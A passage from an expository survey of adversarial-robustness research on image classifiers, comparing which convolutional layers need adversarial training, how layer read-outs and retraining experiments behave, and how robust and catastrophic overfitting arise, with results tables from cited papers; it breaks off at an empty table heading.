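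They combined the scores with a rule called CrossMax to prevent such dominance. It first shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is 0. A class's final score is its third-highest score across the layers, so a wrong class can win only if at least three layers give it relatively high scores. Some robust accuracy remained at 5/255 with this rule.

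Their full defence also retrained the network on a stack of noisy copies of each image at four resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained ResNet152 networks with the published code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. None of the networks was adversarially trained.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
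|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of two such attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average (fourth row) gave the attacker useful gradients, and the images found this way also defeated the original network. Much of the apparent robustness was therefore gradient masking, partly from CrossMax and partly from the random noise. In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues altered the network so that every image had an adversarial version within the allowed perturbation size, and the original evaluation found one for only 60% of them.

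The first version of their report overstated the failure. Its attack ran in several stages and measured the budget from the previous stage's result instead of from the clean image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that the perturbations reached up to 160/255 and that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" against attacks within the proper budget. The corrected figures in the table are 11% and 14%, whereas undefended networks usually end near zero.

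So the hidden layers' agreement with the correct class mostly disappears under an attack that takes those layers into account. The attack could succeed without changing every read-out, and the number it changed can't be determined from the combined classifier's accuracy, so some individual layers may still have favoured the correct class.

### When no later layer could recover the class

A failed read-out does not prove that the information is gone, because a different classifier on the same layer might succeed. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020), second-layer filters were less robust in a naturally trained network than in an adversarially trained one, but this did not rule out a robust classifier on top of the less robust filters. Fragile features in higher layers, however, could limit the robustness of the whole network.

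Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, give an exact condition for when recovery is impossible. Let f be the first few layers, and let u and v be images of different classes, which an attacker changes to ũ and ṽ. If f(ũ) = f(ṽ), the two images have collided. Every later layer receives the same input for both, so no classifier can get both right. The distance between the images, given f, is the smallest budget that allows a collision:

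ε*(u, v) = min over ũ, ṽ with f(ũ) = f(ṽ) of max( ‖u − ũ‖, ‖v − ṽ‖ ).

Without any layers, the attacker has to move both images to the midpoint between them, so ε* is half the distance from u to v. A layer can make the attack easier. In an example from the paper, the "images" are u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5), and f is a ReLU applied to each number. Half the Euclidean distance between them is 6.02. But the attacker can move each image by only 5, to ũ = (4, 0) and ṽ = (4, −5), because the ReLU maps both to (4, 0).

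Bhagoji and colleagues estimate the limits of a network's robustness by linking every pair of images from different classes that can collide within the budget. For each linked pair, the worst-case probabilities that a classifier gives to the two correct classes can add up to at most 1. The lowest average loss that satisfies all these limits is a lower bound for any classifier built on those layers. The search for collisions may miss some, in which case the true minimum loss is higher. PGD-style attacks missed so many that the researchers wrote a search algorithm that solves a series of convex optimisation problems.

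They applied it to two-class problems from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), with Euclidean budgets of 2 to 6. In a fully connected network on MNIST with hidden layers of 300 and 200 units, the minimum loss jumped after the first linear layer and rose clearly again after the first ReLU, but the second linear layer added little. Networks with narrower layers did worse. In a convolutional network, however, the first linear convolution did not raise the minimum loss.

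A linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs discards some directions in the image, so the attacker only has to remove the part of the difference between u and v that the layer retains. An injective layer keeps all inputs distinct, so two images collide after it only if they were already identical before it. Under the framework, such layers are therefore not at fault.

In a typical convolutional network, few layers have outputs smaller than the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values. The four stages of a ResNet-18 adapted to such images output 65,536, 32,768, 16,384 and 8,192 values. The pooling step after them is the first to output fewer values than the image, with 512. ReLUs can still make a wide layer map different images to the same output, but the layer has so many values that enough information usually remains to tell images apart.

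Wang and Cullina add a random linear projection R after the layers under study, so a collision requires only R f(ũ) = R f(ṽ), which is possible because R has few enough outputs. A small example shows why the result is still informative about f. Suppose u = (0, 0) and v = (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the classes. One layer leaves both numbers unchanged, and another multiplies the second by 100. Both layers are injective, and the original distance is 1 in both cases. Now suppose R adds the two outputs together. After the first layer, the attacker must make x₁ + x₂ equal for the two images, which takes a Euclidean budget of 1/√2, or about 0.71. After the second layer, the sum is x₁ + 100x₂, and a budget of 0.01 is enough because the layer magnifies small changes in x₂ enough to cancel the difference between the classes.

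The projection penalises a layer that amplifies features an attacker can easily change relative to those that identify the class. Its advantage over the criticality index is that multiplying all of the layer's outputs by the same factor does not affect the result. A low distance does not prove that the class is unrecoverable, because the projection mixes all features together, whereas trained later layers can give more weight to the reliable ones. In the example, dividing the second number by 100 would do this.

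### How both sets of findings can hold

The maps show that attacked features are unusual, while the read-outs test whether one particular combination of those features still indicates the class. A layer's features can be unusual and still give the correct class in a read-out. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, a and b, and b is almost exactly 0 for every clean image. A read-out on this layer predicts "cat" if a is positive, but the later layers compute a + 50b and predict "cat" if that is positive. An attack changes the layer's output for a cat image from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.04), which moves the vector by only about 11% of its length. No clean image has such a value of b, so the clean and attacked distributions differ. The read-out still predicts "cat" because 0.9 is positive, but the network's output is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so its prediction is wrong.

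The example also shows that early layers can contribute to the error even when the correct class can still be read out from them. In a network without random noise, the final output depends entirely on what each stage passes on, so whatever causes the error must already be present at the end of the first stage, even if it appears in the class scores only near the output. The late layers then give this harmful change enough weight to alter the answer.

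Keeping the early layers and replacing the late ones with something closer to the read-out would stop the attack in the example, but not a new attack aimed at a instead of b. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments, every read-out they targeted directly fell to zero accuracy at 8/255. This fits the failure of late-layer retraining in Siddiqui and Breuel's experiments.

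## Which layers of a convolutional network must be trained adversarially to make it robust?

If a read-out from a layer still gives the correct class, the information has survived up to that layer, but only retraining can show whether the rest of the network could learn to use it under attack. In retraining experiments, a layer is susceptible if it must be trained adversarially before the network becomes robust.

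### Partial retraining

The experimenter first trains a whole network either naturally or adversarially. They then freeze the layers on one side of a cut-off, reinitialize the rest, and retrain those with the other method. Adversarial retraining fits the retrained layers to how the frozen layers transform a perturbation.

Four experiments address this question. Two start with a naturally trained network and adversarially retrain either its early or its late part, which shows how much robustness that part can supply. The other two start with an adversarially trained network and naturally retrain one of the same parts, to measure how much the network's robustness depends on it.

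In 2021, Siddiqui and Breuel retrained parts of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-11 and VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, their adversarial retraining used batches that were half clean and half attacked. Robust accuracy depended mainly on the early modules in every case. Retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness and hardly changed its clean accuracy. When they moved the cut-off between early and late layers through ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the gains in robustness levelled off after about seven layers. The first layer brought the largest gain, but no single layer accounted for most of the total.

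A single cut-off could miss a useful mixture of early and late modules, so the researchers also tried every combination of modules in ResNet-18. Median robust accuracy dropped whenever the initial modules were not trained adversarially.

Siddiqui and Breuel found that the later modules mattered more on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that they used at 224 × 224 pixels, than on CIFAR-10, whose images are smaller. On the full ImageNet, the middle modules of a ResNet-50 also mattered a lot. They suggest that objects fill more of a large image, so a unit must take in a wider area to recognise them. They also point out that most of the weights are in the later modules.

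The Imagenette result is cleaner evidence for this shift than the ImageNet result, because the training settings were the same as on CIFAR-10, except that there were only 9,469 training images instead of 50,000. The ImageNet experiments instead used single-step attacks at 4/255 and left clean images out of the retraining, so image size is not the only possible cause of the shift there.

They conclude that it is "both necessary and sufficient to retrain only the early layers". They did not use the strongest attacks available because, they argue, only the comparison between layers matters. That is reasonable if their test attack, PGD-200, overestimates the robustness of all the hybrid networks by about the same amount, but gradient masking in some of them would distort the comparison.

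### One ResNet cut at three depths

Bakiskan and colleagues (2022) used a small ResNet with one initial convolution followed by four stages, each with four convolutions in its main branch. On CIFAR-10, full adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 48.4% under PGD-100 at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 84.0%. Natural training gave 0% and 94.5%, respectively.

The table below shows robust accuracy for three cuts, with clean accuracy in brackets. The early part always includes the initial convolution, so it has five convolutions when the cut is after stage 1.

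| Early part | Late part | Cut after stage 1 | Cut after stage 2 | Cut after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, frozen | Adversarial, retrained | 43.1% (83.0%) | 17.5% (72.5%) | Training fails |
| Adversarial, retrained | Natural, frozen | 13.6% (17.0%) | 29.8% (52.0%) | 45.8% (78.6%) |
| Adversarial, frozen | Natural, retrained | 1.4% (92.0%) | 12.5% (89.5%) | 29.3% (86.2%) |
| Natural, retrained | Adversarial, frozen | 0.2% (89.4%) | 0.0% (91.7%) | 0.1% (93.8%) |

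When the first five convolutions were naturally trained and frozen, adversarially training the rest still produced most of the robustness of a fully adversarially trained network. Robustness fell sharply as freezing extended into the second stage. The first block of that stage has a convolution in its shortcut because the number of channels changes there. Freezing the block's main branch left robust accuracy at 38.6%, but freezing the shortcut as well reduced it to 24.5%. A trainable shortcut apparently let the network bypass the frozen, naturally trained layers.

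Soon after the start of the third stage, adversarial training stopped working and the network guessed at random. Bakiskan and colleagues think the perturbation had by then grown so large that the later layers could not learn from their input. Their loss figures fit this explanation. Giving all ten classes equal probability yields a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, under any attack. At the last few cut-offs before the collapse, the average loss on attacked test images was already higher, at about 2.39 to 2.40.

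The VGG network tolerated less freezing. Its robust accuracy was 42.5% after full adversarial training, 33.5% with two naturally trained convolutions frozen, and 22.7% with three frozen. With four frozen, training failed.

### The order of training

With the cut at stage 1, the networks in the first and last rows of the table both have five naturally trained convolutions followed by adversarially trained layers, yet their robust accuracies are 43.1% and 0.2%. They differ in which part was trained last. In the first row, it was the late layers, which were trained on attacks that had passed through the natural early layers. In the last row, it was the early layers, which were trained without attacks after the late layers had been trained on top of different early layers.

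The two middle rows show the same effect. With three adversarial stages and a natural fourth, robust accuracy was 45.8% when the adversarial stages were trained last and 29.3% when the natural stage was trained last. Robustness therefore depends on how the two parts work together, and knowing that a layer was adversarially trained is not enough to predict whether it will resist an attack in a given network.

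This also explains why robustness was destroyed when Siddiqui and Breuel naturally retrained two early modules. The same thing happens in the last row of the table, but that doesn't show that a robust network needs adversarially trained layers in those positions. The late layers might have adjusted to naturally trained early layers if they had been free to change.

### Are the early layers necessary and sufficient?

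If "early" means the initial convolution and the first stage, the figures from Bakiskan and colleagues contradict both halves of the claim. The network reached 43.1% without adversarial training of these layers, so that training was not necessary. The control, which retrained the same late layers on top of adversarially trained early layers, reached 47.5%, so naturally trained early layers lowered the result by about 4 percentage points.

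Adversarially retraining only the first five convolutions was not sufficient either. It gave 13.6%, and the network could hardly classify clean images any more. That figure is also unstable, since moving the cut-off by one step gave 7.9% in one direction and 23.7% in the other.

The claim is better supported if "early" includes everything through the third stage. Retraining the first three stages gave 45.8%, and adding the first block of the fourth gave 48.6%, as good as training everything. The last block and the classifier can therefore keep their naturally trained weights. Assuming the usual channel counts (64 in the first stage, doubling at each stage to 512 in the fourth), which match the network's total size, the first three stages contain about a quarter of the weights and the first five convolutions just over 1%. Adversarially training a quarter of the weights can thus be enough,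 but those weights span most of the network's depth.

The second stage is the most likely to need adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell from 43.1% to 17.5% when its layers were also frozen with naturally trained weights. No experiment froze only the second stage, so part of that drop may come from the combined effect of nine consecutive naturally trained convolutions.

These results also differ from the levelling-off after seven layers that Siddiqui and Breuel found in ResNet-18. One possible reason is that the two networks process images at different resolutions. Siddiqui and Breuel used the same ResNet-18, from a standard software library, for all datasets. It shrinks a 32 × 32 image to 8 × 8 before the first stage and to a single position by the fourth. They suggest that on such small images the module they number 4 already performs "a kind of global classification", because clean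 accuracy suddenly dropped when they retrained it adversarially. The ResNet of Bakiskan and colleagues has no pooling step before its first stage, so the "early" layers of the two networks probably have rather different functions.

Bakiskan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about the early layers than their accuracies support, because they rely on the loss. The average loss under attack was 19.8 when five adversarially trained convolutions were frozen and the other layers were trained naturally, compared with 44.2 in the control trained entirely naturally. They argue that the loss is the better measure when accuracy is near zero, because it falls as the network becomes less confident in its wrong answers. But a loss of 19.8 corresponds to a probability of about three in a billion for the correct class, so the early layers reduce the loss but barely hinder the attack.

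The paper reports no repeated runs from which to estimate noise, but two of its tables appear to include the same experiment, in which only the first convolution is retrained. When that layer was retrained naturally in an adversarially trained network, robust accuracy was 13.4% in one table and 14.1% in the other. When it was retrained adversarially in a naturally trained network, clean accuracy was 48.8% in one and 58.3% in the other. Differences of a few points between neighbouring cut-offs therefore mean little, but the gap between 43.1% and 17.5% is too large to be noise of this kind. The gap may not appear at the same depth on larger images, given the shift on Imagenette.

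### Keeping the robust layers and replacing the last ones

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) had already run the experiment in the table's third row on a larger network. They divided the adversarially trained wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues into 17 blocks, reinitialised the last few and retrained those on clean CIFAR-10 images. Retraining only the final normalisation layer and the classifier slightly raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks.

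They attribute the network's robustness to its deep features. This need not conflict with the emphasis on early layers, because deep features depend on every layer before them. Keeping all those layers adversarially trained shows only that the last one or two layers don't need adversarial training, not which of the earlier layers matter.

Even this may depend on the network. In Bakiskan and colleagues' smaller ResNet, retraining only the classifier on clean images lowered robust accuracy from 48.4% to 45.1%. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) repeated the classifier test on several robust models, because Shafahi and colleagues had relied on a single one, and found that clean accuracy could rise noticeably but robust accuracy fell by more. Apparently, the same frozen features can support both robust and fragile classifiers, and training on clean images does not favor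 the robust ones.

### Retraining a single layer

To isolate one layer of an adversarially trained network, Bakiskan and colleagues froze the rest, then reinitialised that layer and retrained it on unperturbed images. In the ResNet, robust accuracy fell from 48.4% to 14.1% when they did this to the first convolution, to 39.2% for the last convolution, and to 45.1% for the classifier. Normalisation layers mattered less than convolutions.

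Depth does not explain the whole pattern, however. The table gives robust accuracy after natural retraining of each main-branch convolution in the four stages.

| Stage | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0%, 13.4% | 21.4%, 24.7% |
| 2 | 15.8%, 18.5% | 26.9%, 31.3% |
| 3 | 24.8%, 23.8% | 30.1%, 34.3% |
| 4 | 32.6%, 34.7% | 37.1%, 39.2% |

In every stage, a natural layer reduced robustness more in the first block than in the second. The first convolution of stage 2 reduced it about as much as the first of stage 1, although it lies four convolutions later. In the VGG network, which has no such blocks, a natural layer reduced robustness most at the second convolution, where robust accuracy was 2.1%, compared with 42.5% for the fully adversarial network. The effect decreased steadily with depth after that.

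These tests are comparable to the last row of the earlier table, because the natural layer was trained last and the other layers could not adjust to it. They measure how badly one natural layer disrupts a finished robust network. A layer can disrupt a finished network and still not need adversarial training. With the first convolution natural and frozen, adversarially training all the other layers gave 47.6%.

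In the reverse test, adversarially retraining any single layer of a naturally trained ResNet or VGG network did not make the network robust. The highest robust accuracy was 9.7% for the ResNet and 10.1% for the VGG network, about the same as the 10% expected from random guessing. Several of the retrained networks also had a clean accuracy of about 10%.

A different kind of first layer might provide robustness that retraining an ordinary one cannot, if the whole network trains with it from the start. Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, designed one with large filters, more channels and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. They report that, without any adversarial training, ResNet, VGG and EfficientNet networks with this layer are competitive with adversarially trained ones. However, Bakiskan and colleagues note that attackers have beaten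 or circumvented most defences built on structural insights, so this result calls for caution.

*DeepDefense* (2025) also finds the largest benefit at the front of the network. It adds a training penalty that aligns a layer's features with the gradient, so that a perturbation along the gradient does less harm. On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped most in the first convolution, and extending it to the first three layers added a smaller gain. Because the penalty acts on gradients, tests for gradient masking are particularly important.

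### Resetting layers without retraining

Resetting a layer without retraining it is a quicker but less direct test. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* resets layers in two ways. Re-initialisation restores the exact random weights the layer had before training, and re-randomisation draws new ones. The paper calls a layer "ambient" if resetting it hardly lowers performance and "critical" if performance collapses. This sense of "critical" is unrelated to the criticality index, because the test uses only clean images.

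In VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the critical layers were early. In ResNets, they were spread throughout the network, often in the first block of a stage, where the shortcut cannot simply copy its input. First blocks also mattered more in the single-layer results of Bakiskan and colleagues. This similarity suggests that some of the damage they measured reflects how much the network depends on a block for any task, not just for resisting attacks.

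A layer that can be reset alone may still matter when other layers are reset too. Resetting all such layers of a ResNet-152 at once gave poor accuracy on CIFAR-10, although a better choice of layers allowed about half of them to be reset together.

Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the resetting test on ResNet-50 under attack. Resetting early layers tended to make the network more robust, which they take as further evidence that those layers are the vulnerable ones. But a network that assigns every image to the same class has a robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, while a naturally trained network with no layers reset has about 0%. A small rise after a reset may therefore mean only that the network's output no longer depends on the image.

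They also found the initial layers much more sensitive to resetting in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in a naturally trained one, and inferred that adversarial training changes these layers greatly. The original resetting experiments give little support for that inference, because in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, a layer's sensitivity had no obvious relation to how far its weights had moved during training.

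*Are All Layers Created Equal?* includes a small defence based on ambient layers. For each image, the network replaces randomly chosen residual blocks with blocks that have random weights. In one version of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 12.8% to 71.2% under FGSM but only from 0.3% to 9.7% under PGD, and clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 87.7%. The much smaller gain under PGD suggests that the randomness mostly obscures the gradient. The paper warns that attacks designed for random classifiers might break the defence completely.

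More recent work resets early layers to a point partway through training. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied natural corruptions such as noise and blur, not attacks. The researchers froze early layers from different epochs of natural training and retrained the rest. When the early layers came from an early epoch, the loss changed less sharply under input perturbations, even after the later layers were retrained. When the researchers returned a ResNet-50's early layers to such a state and then trained them only gently, accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images rose from 39.2% to 43.1%. Early layers can therefore limit what later ones achieve on natural corruptions too, but this result is not a reason to expect a similar gain against an attacker who chooses the worst perturbation.

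### Semirobustness

Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, try to prove that robust early layers can make the rest of a network robust. They call the first j layers semirobust if some read-out Gⱼ can classify their output under attack. For two classes labelled −1 and +1, the condition is

average over (x, y) of [ min over permitted δ of y · Gⱼ(Fⱼ(x + δ)) ] ≥ γⱼ.

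The product is positive when the read-out has the correct sign, and γⱼ is the guaranteed average.

This is a weak requirement, because Gⱼ can be any function, including one that nobody knows how to train. If a layer keeps all images distinct, a complicated enough Gⱼ could undo the layer and apply the best robust classifier available. Layers can be semirobust without adversarial training. The first five naturally trained convolutions in the experiments of Bakiskan and colleagues were semirobust in roughly this sense, since later layers could reach 43.1% on top of them.

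The main theorem states that if the first a layers are semirobust, the later ones are too, provided that each later layer j meets two assumptions. Let hⱼ be the layer's output for an attacked image. The first assumption is that hⱼ₋₁ and hⱼ share at least a certain amount of mutual information within each class, which means that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second assumption concerns the ratio

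rⱼ = p(hⱼ₋₁, hⱼ | y) / [ p(hⱼ₋₁ | y) · p(hⱼ | y) ],

which equals 1 everywhere if the two outputs are independent. There must be a constant Uⱼ such that the average of rⱼ is at most Uⱼ and

average of y · [ Gⱼ(hⱼ) − Gⱼ₋₁(hⱼ₋₁) ] ≥ 1 + Uⱼ.

The proof assumes that, under attack, the read-out's score for the correct class rises by at least 1 + Uⱼ from one layer to the next. If the score is already positive at layer a and rises at every later layer, it is still positive at the end. The last step of the proof relies on this assumption, and the mutual information contributes little.

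The assumption is also very hard to satisfy. The average of rⱼ is never below 1, so the score has to rise by at least 2 at each layer. The read-outs are defined to return a label, −1 or +1, so the average score lies between −1 and 1. It can rise by 2 only if the previous read-out was wrong on every image and the next one is right on every image, and no later layer could repeat that rise. Allowing read-outs with unlimited scores removes the contradiction, but then multiplying Gⱼ by a large constant can produce the required rise whenever layer j already supports a robust read-out, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish.

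The paper's experiments are more useful than its theorem. Craig and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first naturally and then adversarially. They then restored the natural weights in the last 4 or 12 of its 18 layers, froze the earlier layers, and retrained the restored ones adversarially for up to ten epochs. All attacks had a budget of 8/255.

| Robust accuracy | AutoAttack | PGD-10 |
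|---|---|---|
| All layers adversarial | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| Last 4 layers natural | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| The same 4 layers retrained adversarially | 39.6% | 36.5% |
| Last 12 layers natural | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| The same 12 layers retrained adversarially | 40.1% | 33.7% |

Robust early layers did not protect the naturally trained layers after them. Retraining the late layers for a few epochs recovered much of the lost robustness.

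The AutoAttack results that Craig and colleagues emphasise, in which the retrained networks matched the original, look unreliable. AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD-10, so accuracy under it should be lower, but the reported accuracy is 6 points higher. Elsewhere in the paper, a fully adversarially trained ResNet-18 has an AutoAttack accuracy of 34.1% on CIFAR-10. They also used test accuracy to decide when to stop retraining and reported the best of ten trials, which favours the retrained networks. Under PGD, where the figures are more plausible, the retrained networks stayed 2 to 5 points below the original.

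Mutual information did not distinguish the robust networks from the fragile ones either. Craig and colleagues acknowledge that it was often about as high between natural late layers as between retrained ones, even though the networks with natural late layers were much less robust.

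## Which layers overfit during adversarial training?

Retraining experiments show which layers need adversarial training, but after a certain point, further training can make a network less robust on new images. A layer is susceptible in this sense if its weights cause the decline. The evidence points to the late layers in PGD adversarial training and to the early layers in single-step adversarial training, which can fail much more suddenly.

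### How robust accuracy peaks and falls

In natural training, people usually train for as long as they can because test accuracy tends to keep improving. In 2020, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* showed that doing the same in adversarial training reduces robust accuracy on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter adversarially trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

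The same pattern appeared on three other datasets. Further training of publicly released robust ImageNet models at 4/255 reduced robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%, averaged over the last five epochs. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly smoothed the accuracy curve and lowered its peak, but did not prevent the decline. Wider networks reached higher peaks but also lost much of the gain by the end of training.

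### The baseline that fine-tuning has to beat

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint (the saved weights) from the peak instead of the last one. Rice, Wong and Kolter found that this matched the gains of nearly all recent improvements on adversarial training. Their main example is TRADES, whose loss function balances clean and robust accuracy. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6% under PGD-20 at 8/255, while plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture under the same attack. The published TRADES result also came from an early checkpoint, and when they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%.

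Choosing the checkpoint by its test accuracy slightly inflates the result, so they also chose one using 1,000 held-out training images. With a PreAct ResNet-18, which applies normalisation and the ReLU before each convolution, this checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.1% under PGD, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set. Standard remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Penalties on large weights gave 44.8% to 47.0%, and two forms of data augmentation gave 50.9% and 51.2%. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, did clearly better, at 59.8%.

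Any method that fine-tunes selected layers therefore has to beat the early-stopped network. If fine-tuning three layers raised the final wide ResNet's robust accuracy from 48.6% to 54%, the result would still be worse than the 56.8% checkpoint from the original training run. Researchers also need to choose both the early-stopped and fine-tuned checkpoints on held-out images, because picking the best of many on the test set favours the method with more checkpoints.

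*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that longer training improves clean accuracy, so stopping early gives up some of it. Figures in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* suggest that the loss is small and depends on the network. Between the best and the final checkpoint of a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 84.0%, while robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 fell from 52.3% to 44.4%. In a larger WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy also fell slightly, so stopping early did not reduce it.

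### Evidence that the late layers are responsible

Nguyen and colleagues divided networks into a series of layers, examined how each affects robust overfitting, and traced most of it to the later layers. They then built a training method that, within each batch, updates the earlier layers as usual but puts an additional restraint on updates to the later ones. They designed two versions and report that the method eliminated robust overfitting and made networks more robust than standard adversarial training did. If restraining only the later layers is enough, robust overfitting must depend heavily on what happens there.

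Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani tested the layers more directly in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024). During adversarial training of a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they erased half of the weights in one stage at a time, then let the network relearn. Erasing weights in the third or fourth stage narrowed the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images by holding down accuracy on the training images. The gap did not narrow when they erased weights in the first or second stage.

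The stages differ greatly in size, which weakens this comparison. In a ResNet-18 with the usual channel counts, erasing half of each stage's weights removes about 4.2 million from the fourth stage and about 74,000 from the first. The late stages may therefore overfit because of their position or because the last two hold about 94% of the weights. An experiment that erased equal numbers of weights, or used a network of constant width, could separate the two explanations.

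Ramkumar and colleagues erased far less in their full method. From epoch 105, shortly after the first learning rate cut, they replaced a random 3.5% of the weights in the last two stages with new random values every five epochs. They also kept a second network whose weights were a running average of the first's, and added a loss term that drew the first network's predictions towards the second's. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

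| Training method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| With resets only | 47.7% | 44.6% |
| With resets and averaged weights | 50.9% | 49.3% |
| With resets, averaged weights and the loss term | 51.4% | 51.3% |
| Averaged weights without resets | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| TRADES | 48.4% | 46.9% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.3% | 49.6% |

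Resets alone recovered two of the five points lost to overfitting, and 4.4 of the 7.9 points lost under PGD-20. They did not improve the best checkpoint, probably because it dates from before the first reset. Stopping early would therefore have produced a more robust network than training to the end with resets. Resets were more useful when combined with weight averaging. Averaging alone reached a good peak but ended at 43.8%, while averaging with resets ended at 49.3%.

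A narrower gap between training and test accuracy is also a poor measure of success. The full method reduced the gap under PGD from 47.6 to 12.5 points, but 23 points of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the training images (69% instead of 92%) and only 12 from higher accuracy on the test images.

The results in the table also update the 2020 conclusion that hardly anything beats early stopping. Adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to keep its loss low even when its weights are shifted in the direction that raises the loss most, beats the early-stopped baseline by 2.6 points, and the full forgetting method beats it by 3.7. A fine-tuning method still needs to beat early stopping, but beating it by a point or two no longer puts the method ahead of the alternatives.

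### What the late layers could be memorising

Explanations of robust overfitting mostly concern the training images, but differ on which images cause it. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to excessive memorisation of "one-hot" labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) traces it to attacked images with a small loss. Leaving these out of training eliminated robust overfitting, while leaving out images with a large loss did not. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead attributes robust overfitting to the fitting of hard images.

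The last two accounts may be more similar than they appear. The 2022 paper focuses on images whose loss has become small because the network grew more robust during training. Some of these could be hard images that the network learned to fit, so they would count as hard at the start of training and easy by the time the decline sets in.

None of this shows which layers overfit, but the structure of a ResNet makes the late ones more likely to memorise training images. In a ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10, a first-stage filter operates at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions per image, so its few weights have to suit millions of patches. Tailoring the filter to one training image would disturb all the others. In the fourth stage, the maps have only 4 × 4 = 16 positions, and there are 57 times as many weights as in the first. These layers can learn to link a combination of features found in just a few attacked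 training images to the right label, which lowers the training loss without helping the network classify new images.

The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, since widening a network raised its peak robust accuracy in Rice, Wong and Kolter's experiments. It may still matter more for some architectures. Gopal (2025), in *SAFER Sharpness Aware layer selective Finetuning for Enhanced Robustness in vision*, argues that transformers overfit more because they have more parameters, and that this overfitting needs to be restrained more explicitly.

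### Catastrophic overfitting starts in the early layers

Training with FGSM is much faster than training with PGD. On one graphics card, an epoch took Lin and colleagues 11.0 seconds with FGSM and 59.1 seconds with PGD-10. But FGSM training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy under multi-step attacks falls from its peak to almost zero within a few updates. The network still resists the single-step attack it trains on because it has learned to make that step harmless, which is a form of gradient masking.

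Lin and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM from a random starting point, with a budget of 16/255. To find where the collapse begins, they added random noise to the weights of layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 in turn and measured how much the loss changed. At the peak of robustness, the early layers were the least sensitive to this noise. They were the first to become more sensitive when the collapse began and were the most sensitive afterwards, while the late layers changed relatively little. The largest singular values of the early filters, which limit how much a filter can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

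Lin and colleagues then removed weights from the collapsed network. Removing the largest 10% in layers 1 to 5 lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 points, from about 26%, and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Removing small weights had almost no effect, and removing large weights from layers 14 to 17 had less effect than removing them from the early layers. They conclude that large early weights form "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which protect only against the single-step attack. The fall under FGSM supports this, but the rise under PGD is weak evidence that any real robustness returned, because 2.65% is still well below the 10% expected from guessing.

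Their remedy, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation (LAP), shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss before each update. For layer l of L, the strength of the shift is

λₗ = β · ( 1 − (ln l / ln(L + 1))^γ ),

where β is the overall strength and γ = 0.3. In a network with 17 layers, the first layer gets the full β, the second 0.35β, the fifth 0.16β and the last less than 0.01β. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, with the same budget in training and testing.

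| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
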